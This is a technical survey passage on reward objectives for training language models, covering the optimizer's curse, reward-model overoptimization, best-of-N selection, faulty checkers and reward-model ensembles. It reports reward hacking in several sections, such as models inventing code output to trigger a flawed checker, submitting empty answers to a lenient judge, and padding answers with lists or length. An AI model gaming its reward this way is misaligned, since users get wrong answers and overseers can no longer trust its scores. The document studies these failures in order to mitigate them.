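Other systems soon beat some of TTT-Discover's results. *Aster* (2026) reports an Erdős bound of 0.380874 after 40 iterations, and a cell-denoising score of 0.711 compared with TTT-Discover's 0.709. Its Erdős construction is a step function with 8,192 pieces, while TTT-Discover's has 600 and its checker rejected anything above 1,000. The finer construction may explain the tiny improvement in the bound. *EvoDuet* (September 2026) includes web searches for the code behind constructions with bounds of about 0.38086 to 0.38087, so the record has probably been beaten again.

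### Why an assistant needs a different objective

These tasks suit risk seeking because a program can easily check each attempt, and bad attempts waste only computing time. Suppose an attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of setting a record and is otherwise worthless. Over 25,600 attempts, at least one success is almost certain. The same policy would be useless as an assistant, because 999 out of 1,000 users would get a worthless answer and many couldn't tell. Yuksekgonul and colleagues likewise distinguish ordinary reinforcement learning, which aims to produce a policy that people will use repeatedly, from discovery, which aims to find one solution and so can use a policy that performs badly on average.

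Milder risk seeking can still be useful in a model that answers only once. With 0/1 rewards and λ = 2, RS-GRPO shifts effort towards hard prompts without teaching the model to gamble, and its average pass@1 usually matched or beat GRPO's. In one comparison, 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. The model lost some reliability, though, as another 3% went from always solved to usually solved and only 1% went the other way.

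## When the highest scores are wrong

TTT-Discover can aim for the highest reward because a program measures most of what its designers want. Other rewards contain larger errors, and the highest reward in a set is likely to be one that an error has raised. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*. When an analyst estimates the value of several options, the highest estimate is probably too high, even if each estimate is right on average. The option with the highest estimate therefore turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated.

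If all the options have the same true value, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest score is overestimated by an average of 0.56 when there are two options, 0.85 when there are three, 1.54 when there are ten and 2.51 when there are 100. The overestimate shrinks as the true values get further apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures.

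Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move noisier estimates further. This removes the disappointment, but it doesn't always change the choice. If the expected value was the same for every option and the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment applies the same increasing linear function to every estimate, which leaves their order unchanged. For the same reason, no increasing transform of a single reward can stop best-of-k sampling from picking an overrated response.

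### Quality plus error

Suppose a response's reward is r = v + e, where v is its true quality and e is the reward model's error. Scoring the same response again gives the same error. Across the base policy's responses, let v and e be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Exponential weighting multiplies each response's probability by exp(λr) = exp(λv)·exp(λe), where the reward r is the sum of quality v and error e. If v and e are independent and normal, this raises the mean of each by λ times its variance. With λ = 2 and variances of 1, mean quality and mean error both rise by 2, so the mean reward rises by 4 and half of that gain comes from quality. If the error has variance 3 instead, the mean reward rises by 8 and only a quarter of the gain comes from quality, but quality still rises by 2.

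The larger error also uses up more of the KL budget. At a KL of 4, quality rises by 2.83 with no error, by 2 with an error variance of 1, and by 1.41 with an error variance of 3. Best-of-k behaves similarly. When quality and error have equal variances, the best of 100 responses has an average reward of 3.55, of which 1.77 is quality. In this model, the reward under a risk-seeking objective overstates the gain in quality, but the objective never makes the responses worse.

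### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

This reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a above 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the base policy's rewards have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

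Their construction leaves the policy almost unchanged but gives rewards above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t. These rewards add at least c to the average. If G(t) is the base policy's chance of exceeding t, the KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/G(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/G(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t rises. For example, let G(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy changes 1% of its responses, its average reward rises by about 15, and the KL is 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the KL is 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with G(t) = e^(−t), a gain of about 10 would require a KL of about 10 at either threshold.

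Kwa and colleagues then show that if true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when the KL is close to zero. The policy therefore gets an enormous reward while its responses are almost no better than the base policy's. This part of the argument doesn't assume that error and quality are independent. But it proves only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow.

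They also prove a positive result. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Independence matters here. In their counterexample, quality is normal with variance 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest rewards almost all go to mediocre responses with lucky errors. If we keep only responses above an ever higher reward threshold, their average quality never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected responses crowd towards the top of the range, so it is 1.)

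Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards have heavy tails by scoring 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B. The scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search didn't cover every possible sequence, but it found no sign of the catastrophic case.

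A convex transform can create a heavy tail where none existed. In the normal example above, training on the raw reward is safe, but if we train on exp(r/2) instead, the transformed reward is log-normal, which has a heavy tail. A policy that produces transformed rewards above a million with probability 1 in 100,000 raises the average transformed reward from 1.3 to more than 11, at a KL of about 0.002, while average quality rises by about 0.0001. The entropic objective avoids this because it takes a logarithm after averaging. A real reward model has a highest score, so the failure can't be unlimited, but the example is a reason to avoid putting an exponential reward inside a KL penalty unless the reward is bounded.

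Bounding each reward rules out the catastrophic case, but bounding only the average reward doesn't. Once the average is high, a policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by raising the reward further, and any real improvement can disappear as the divergence falls. Kwa and colleagues add that bounds can do harm when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

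### Gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

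As the proxy score rose, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d).

Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve would peak at about n = 150, where the KL is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

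Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall later in optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion parameters, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

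The optimizer's curse can explain why the gold score rose more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it fell, because quality always rises with reward when errors are independent and normal. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the policy may write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and quality are dependent, because the reward models they tested had light tails.

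Two later papers extended the experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm is probably not essential. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its new law, derived from information theory, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

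In all the gold-model experiments, the gold model is a language model. It may share mistakes with the proxies trained on its labels, and the experiments can't measure how far its judgments differ from people's.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

The same rise and fall can happen without any training, simply because a system draws more samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how bad it can get. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses, and let m(y) be the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of response y. This factor averages 1 under the base policy and is never above N, so its mean square is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the chosen response is then at most

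√(N·ε²).

Suppose a reward model scores responses from 0 to 1, and its scores are exact except on 1 in 10,000 responses, which are worthless but score 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-100 returns one of the worthless responses 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

The total loss also depends on coverage, the probability the base policy gives to good responses. Drawing more samples makes the set more likely to contain a good one, and this part of the loss falls roughly as 1/N while the error term rises. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems even the best choice of N leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss of order ε.

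Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which is based on the average squared probability ratio. The optimal model multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff, so the factor grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. With the cutoff at 2, the factor for a response scoring 10 is four times as large as for one scoring 4. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it is about 400 times as large.

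The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over single answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, χ² method | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

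With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made the GSM8K answers worse than no selection. The χ² method prevented this, but its gain of 0.9 is within the margin of error. With stronger reward models, most differences were also within the margin of error. The comparison also gave the χ² method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned its penalty but kept N fixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on GSM8K, but results with its own pessimistic scoring rule kept improving as N grew.

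Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep best-of-n but tune n. They argue that average quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so a simple search can find the best n. They state this for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. If a response at quantile u of the reward has quality u − u^10 + 0.5u^100, average quality is 0.41 for a single response, 0.53 for best-of-3, 0.31 for best-of-50 and 0.46 for best-of-1,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the reward rises.

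Khalaf and colleagues also use a softer rule, which picks a sample with probability proportional to exp(λr) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In one test, they scored 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between reward and quality in the top 5%. From about n = 50, the soft rule with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. A finite λ is the cautious choice here, because best-of-n corresponds to an infinite λ. In a second test, which used a gold model and small proxies trained partly on wrong labels, some proxies were so bad that the best policy was to ignore them. Tuning either rule requires true scores for a sample of responses, and these must come from a better judge.

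### Checkers that pass wrong answers

A checker that gives only 0 or 1 has no extreme scores, but it can pass wrong answers. Suppose 0.1% of a model's samples on a hard problem are correct, and another 0.5% are wrong but pass. Then five sixths of the rewarded samples are wrong. The table assumes that the checker passes 0.5% of wrong answers on every problem. The last two columns give the weight that each objective puts on the problem, compared with a weight of 1 in ordinary training.

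| Truly correct | Share of passing answers that are wrong | pass@8 weight | MaxRL weight, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 4% | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 33% | 7.2 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 83% | 7.7 | 89 |

Objectives that favour rare successes therefore give the most weight to the least trustworthy successes. The harm this does depends on whether the checker's errors are random. If the checker passes each correct answer with probability a and each wrong one with probability b, the expected reward is b + (a − b)p, and its gradient is (a − b)∇p. The rewards for wrong answers cancel out on average, and the update points in the right direction if a is greater than b. The same holds for log p, though a batch with a single success still has a five-in-six chance of reinforcing a wrong answer.

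*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested random errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. The model learned when a was greater than b, stalled when they were equal and collapsed when b was greater. The kind of error also mattered. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, the final score was 20.8 without errors. At a − b = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted wrong ones.

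Real checkers usually make the same mistakes repeatedly, so the errors don't cancel out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. When it passed any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

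Both words guaranteed a reward. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum, but to use "python", the model learned to write code it couldn't run and invent the output. False passes were very rare when the collapse began, so measuring a checker's error rate before training wouldn't have predicted it.

Natural errors can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) in some runs and about 105 extra tests per task in others. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On new tasks, the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.2 points better, and the preregistered analysis put the upper limit on that gain at 0.75 points. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About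 48% were wrong, and the rest failed because of quirks in the tests.

False passes were as common at the start of training as later, so the model apparently didn't learn to exploit the tests. This is probably because each wrong program passed on only one task, whereas "python" passed on every problem. A shortcut that always passes earns more reward than honest attempts that sometimes fail, so training teaches the model to use it even on problems it could have solved. Without such a shortcut, false passes may do little damage. In the example with five wrong passes for every correct one, a policy that kept only its passing answers would be right 17% of the time, up from 0.1%.

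Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the studies they review that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) also found that checkers make systematic errors in mathematics. Most of these errors are rejections of correct answers because of formatting, which do little to encourage cheating. On one set of 500 problems in the review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge passed 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study, training against such a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

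Egashira and colleagues, Zhang, and *Rate or Fate?* all trained with GRPO or close variants, so their results don't show how much worse these errors become under pass@k or log p. The weights suggest that a model trained on those objectives would find a rare shortcut sooner, particularly on problems where it has almost no honest successes to compete with the shortcut.

### Errors that a concave curve leaves behind

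A concave reward transform removes most of the incentive to raise an already high score. Suppose an honest answer scores 4 and a flawed one scores 10 because of a scoring error. With raw reward and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer against the honest one by about 400. With the log-sigmoid centred at 2 and β = 0.36, the value that gave equal KL in the three-response example, training multiplies them by 1.4. This fits the earlier finding that log-sigmoid training reduced shortcuts such as unnecessary lists.

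Errors at ordinary scores remain, and the curve can increase their effect. If an error raises a flawed answer to 2 while a better one scores 1, raw reward multiplies the flawed answer's odds by 2.7 and the log-sigmoid by 5.6. At equal KL, flattening the top shifts optimization pressure to the lower part of the scale, so the reward model has to be accurate there. Flattening also doesn't identify the error at the top. The flawed answer that scores 10 still counts as excellent, so training doesn't teach the policy to avoid it.

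When rewards are only 0 or 1, a concave transform has no range of high scores to flatten. It has to act on the success probability instead, which gives more weight to hard problems and therefore to their false passes. Reducing MaxRL's samples from 128 to 16 would lower the weight in the table's last row from 89 to 14, but it would also weaken the signal from rare correct answers. A better checker avoids that trade-off, and Zhang's experiment suggests where to use it. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false passes that training later rewarded, so a designer could find the riskiest tasks in advance and write more tests for those alone.

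## Doubt about the reward model versus variation among outputs

No test can settle whether an answer is helpful in the way that extra tests can expose a flawed program. A designer can instead train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. A single response then gets several scores, and a curve that penalizes variation among those scores has a different effect from one that penalizes variation among responses.

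### Where the spread comes from

When a policy samples different responses to a prompt, they receive different rewards. The policy can remove this variation by always giving the same response. It has less control over chance in the environment, such as a website that fails on one visit and works on the next, and can only choose actions that depend less on luck. Doubt about the reward model comes from missing knowledge. A given response has one correct reward, but the designer doesn't know what it is, and sampling the response again won't reveal it.

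Suppose three reward models score one response 4, 4 and −4 relative to the reference, and all three score another response 1. If we average the scores and then apply the log-sigmoid, the disputed response gets −0.23 and the agreed one gets −0.31, so the disputed response ranks higher. If we apply the log-sigmoid to each score and then average, the disputed response gets −1.35 and ranks lower. Transforming first penalizes doubt about the reward model as well as variation among responses, whereas averaging first removes the disagreement before the log-sigmoid is applied, so only variation among responses is penalized.

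With fixed rewards and no KL penalty, an unrestricted policy ends up giving the same response whichever curve is used. Here, the order of the two steps changes which response the policy ends up giving.

Averaging the probabilities of beating the reference is enough to reject the disputed response, even without the log-sigmoid's risk aversion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three scores correspond to probabilities of 98%, 98% and 2%, which average 66%, compared with 73% for the agreed response. Raw rewards are log-odds, and averaging them instead lets two very confident models outweigh the third.

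A grader that randomly returned 4 two-thirds of the time and −4 otherwise would also give −1.35, but the consequences for users would differ. If 1,000 users get the response and chance decides each outcome separately, about 667 get a good result. If instead one of the three reward models is right about everyone, either all 1,000 get a good result or all get a bad one.

Errors can also be independent or shared across responses. Suppose a policy gives A and B equally often. One reward model scores them 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4. The models disagree about each response, but both give the policy an average score of 2. If one model had scored both responses 4 and the other had scored both 0, they would disagree about the average too. A penalty on the models' disagreement about each response treats the two cases alike. To distinguish them, the designer has to average each reward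 model's scores over the policy's responses before applying the curve.

### Fine-tuning on the worst outputs

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) deals with variation among outputs. It uses CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction of outcomes, to make toxic text less likely. The models completed film reviews, Wikipedia comments and web text, often from hostile openings, and a classifier rewarded positive or non-toxic completions.

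They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, on positive or non-toxic text. At each step of reinforcement learning, they then sampled 128 completions and ran PPO on those with the lowest scores. Training only on failures from the start would give the model few good completions to learn from, so they kept all 128 for the first 30 steps. They then steadily reduced the share to 40% for film reviews and 20% for Wikipedia comments, reaching those levels only in the last 5% of training. Over the whole run, they trained on about 73% of the completions for film reviews and 62% for Wikipedia comments, so the objective was much milder overall than at its final setting.

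The table compares this method with ordinary training on average reward. Higher scores are better. The hard prompts are those with the most negative or toxic openings. The GPT-J results and the averages over all prompts come from single runs, and the other figures come from three runs.

| Task and model | Hard prompts, ordinary | Hard prompts, risk-averse | All prompts, ordinary | All prompts, risk-averse |
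|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (6B) | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

Surprisingly, the average reward rose along with the tail. At a given KL, no policy can have a higher average reward than the policy that is optimal for raw reward, so either ordinary training stopped well short of that optimum or the risk-averse policy moved further from the base model. The second explanation has some support, because the risk-averse models predicted ordinary positive reviews slightly less well and the controller that adjusted the KL penalty received only the completions that the method kept. A comparison at equal KL would show how much of the gain comes from the objective.

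The results are also better evidence about hard prompts than about rare failures. The method ranks completions of different prompts against each other, so the lowest scores come mostly from hostile openings. In effect, it changes how much each prompt counts, as pass@k does. The test also averages over hostile openings. A model that answered a harmless prompt well 99 times and abusively once could go unnoticed.

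The updates also differ from the CVaR gradient. In that gradient, a completion's credit is its reward minus the threshold, so no completion in the tail gets positive credit. The PPO code instead centres the credits on zero within the kept batch, which makes some of the bad completions more likely.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR within each prompt, which is closer to the stated aim of preventing rare harmful answers. The method also lets the user choose the fraction α after training. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, which adds about 1% to the parameters of a 70-million-parameter model. A second network learns the CVaR threshold for each prompt and α.

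The adjustable model was trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. On a set of prompts about harmful behaviour, its worst 20% of answers averaged 8.54 on a safety score. A model trained separately to do best on that measure scored 8.58, and one trained at α = 0.9 scored 5.57. The untrained model, given a prompt describing the desired caution, scored only 0.98. Another language model, acting as judge, slightly preferred the separately trained models to the adjustable one.

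Some of the baseline figures can't be right. On film reviews, where the score is a probability and so can't exceed 1, one fixed model averages 0.69 over its worst 60% of outputs and 0.89 over its worst 80%. The outputs between those two points would have to average 1.49. The size of the trade-off between performance on the worst outputs and average performance is therefore uncertain. Liu and colleagues also leave open how a deployer should choose α, and warn that a user could raise it to make a model less careful.

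None of this protects against errors in the reward. If a classifier mistakes a toxic completion for a harmless one, the completion gets a high score, drops out of the tail and no longer affects training. Chaudhary and colleagues used the same classifiers for training and testing, so they couldn't have detected such cases.

### Several reward models instead of one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with an ensemble of reward models, which all score the same response. They trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. For the disputed response with scores of 4, 4 and −4, these methods give 1.33, −4 and, at λ = 0.5, −5.78. The agreed response gets 1 under all three,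 so only the mean ranks the disputed response higher.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell at large enough n when the ensemble's rewards were averaged, but not when the minimum was used or the variance was penalized.

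The 75% figure compares final scores, which for the single reward models were past their peak. Part of it therefore reflects the loss from sampling too many responses and ranking them with a single model, which a designer could also prevent by stopping earlier.

In PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the fall in gold score, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement. Disagreement between the reward models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew by about 150% when PPO maximized the ensemble's mean reward, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. Maximizing the mean had moved the policy towards responses that some of the models scored too highly. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well.

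### Errors that every model shares

Averaging reward models removes only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased. It also shows that if the models share a bias, reward hacking persists however many models there are.

In the earlier normal example, quality and error had equal variances, and the highest-reward response out of 100 had an average quality of 1.77. Suppose half of the error variance is common to all reward models and the other half is separate for each. Averaging five models then raises the quality to 1.98, and averaging infinitely many raises it to only 2.05, compared with 2.51 for a perfect reward. The models don't disagree about the common half of the error, so a variance penalty can't remove it either.

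In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much real reward models agree. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each, changing only the random seed. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But two from different pretraining runs chose a different best response from the same 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant dialogues.

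Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from separate pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from separate runs reached 90%. Averaging the models' rewards was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Caution therefore mattered less, and variety among the models more, than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

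Even the ensembles of reward models with different pretraining didn't stop several forms of reward hacking. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary has fewer claims to get wrong.

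Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extend the same pattern, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, beyond their training data. The models' scores then agree most closely on the outputs for which the training data provide the least evidence.

Combining reward models also requires a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry rewards lack. Adding 10 to all of one model's scores on a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the outputs, but its score would then rarely be the minimum across the models. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

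*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computing resources needed by giving one network three output layers, each producing its own score. In its PPO experiments, this performed about as well as three separate reward models. But the three outputs share nearly all of the network, and the results from separate pretraining runs suggest that such outputs would share more mistakes than separate models would.

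### One formula for cautious rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from the entropic objective. Let p be the designer's beliefs about the reward of one fixed response. An adversary may shift these beliefs towards low rewards, but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence. The resulting reward is

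r_cautious = min over q of { E_q[r] + τ·KL(q‖p) } = −τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

The formula has the same form as the risk-averse formula for a policy's responses, but it averages over the possible rewards for a single response.

For large τ, the earlier approximation of the entropic objective by mean and variance gives

r_cautious ≈ μ − σ²/(2τ),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the possible rewards. As τ grows without limit, this becomes the mean. At a finite τ it is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). If p is a normal distribution, the average of exp(−r/τ) is exactly exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), so the variance formula is exact as well.

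As τ shrinks, the lowest score dominates the average and the result approaches that score. With K reward models, the result lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus τ log K. The table gives the values for the disputed response, along with the optimistic version of the formula.

| τ | Exact cautious reward | Variance formula | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.89 | −69.8 | 3.96 |
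| 1 | −2.90 | −5.78 | 3.59 |
| 4 | −0.56 | −0.44 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The exact formula ranks the disputed response below the agreed one for any τ up to about 22. The variance formula is accurate at τ = 4 and above, but at τ = 1 it gives a lower reward than any of the three models did.

Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β, the strength of the policy's KL penalty, which gives μ − σ²/(2β) and leaves no extra setting to tune. They say they do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients have different purposes. This default can make λ very large. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in PPO, λ would be 50, although 0.1 had been enough to keep the disagreement from growing much. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ may partly compensate for poor uncertainty estimates.

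The optimistic reward is τ log E_p[exp(r/τ)]. Its derivation sets τ = β and shifts the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero, which allows exp(r/β) to be treated as the probability that a response is good. It then averages this probability over the possible rewards and applies Bayes' rule. Because the exponential gives more weight to high rewards, a response whose reward is uncertain scores above its mean reward μ. Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't require this optimism, because a designer who maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty would use μ.

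Each reward model, used alone, would multiply a response's probability by a factor exp(r/β). When τ = β, the rules differ only in how they combine these factors. The optimistic rule takes their arithmetic mean, averaging the rewards gives their geometric mean, the cautious formula takes their harmonic mean, and the minimum rule takes the smallest factor. At β = 1, the optimistic rule multiplies the odds of the disputed response against the agreed one by 13, averaging the rewards multiplies them by 1.4, the cautious formula by 0.02, and the minimum rule by 0.007.

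The paper contains no experiments, and its formulas are only as accurate as the beliefs put into them. An ordinary reward model gives one number with no measure of doubt. Using five models gives a variance, but even if their scores are independent draws from p, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. The training labels also lose information, because they record a 51% preference and a 99% preference in the same way. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded confidence instead. That could improve calibration, the match between stated uncertainty and actual error rates, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that the raters share.

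### Taking the minimum without a reward model

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, bring the minimum rule to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They split the preference data into separate parts and train a policy on each, using small sets of added weights on a shared base model. A DPO policy π_m implies the reward β log(π_m/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. Taking the lowest of these implied rewards and solving the usual KL-regularized problem gives

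π_out(y) ∝ min over m of c_m·π_m(y),

where c_m corrects for the arbitrary constants.

Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If no correction is needed, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 20%, 60% and 20%. The second answer, which has a moderate probability under both policies, becomes more likely than the top answer of either policy.

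To sample from this distribution, the system draws an answer from one policy. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives it, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. Here it accepts half its draws. It takes longer to answer when the policies disagree more. A faster version approximates the rule one token at a time.

For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas the guarantees for ordinary DPO require coverage of every policy it might choose. They also report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Training the policies on separate data should make their errors more independent, though each policy then learns from fewer comparisons.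 The policies still share a base model and a pool of judgments, so taking the minimum would not remove a preference for long answers that they all share.

### Bold about outputs, cautious about rewards

A designer can seek risk among outputs while avoiding it in the reward model, because drawing more samples can turn up a better output but doesn't resolve doubt about the reward model. Suppose three reward models score the outputs of two policies. A quarter of the time, policy A gives an answer that all three score 4, and otherwise it gives one that they all score 0. Policy B always gives the same response, which they score 4, 4 and −4. On a single draw, A averages 1 and B averages 1.33. With four draws, A produces at least one 4-point answer 68% of the time, and its best answer averages 2.73. B produces the same response four times, so the designer is as unsure of its quality as before.

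A combined objective first scores each response cautiously and then looks for the best one:

E[max(r_cautious(y₁), …, r_cautious(y_k))].

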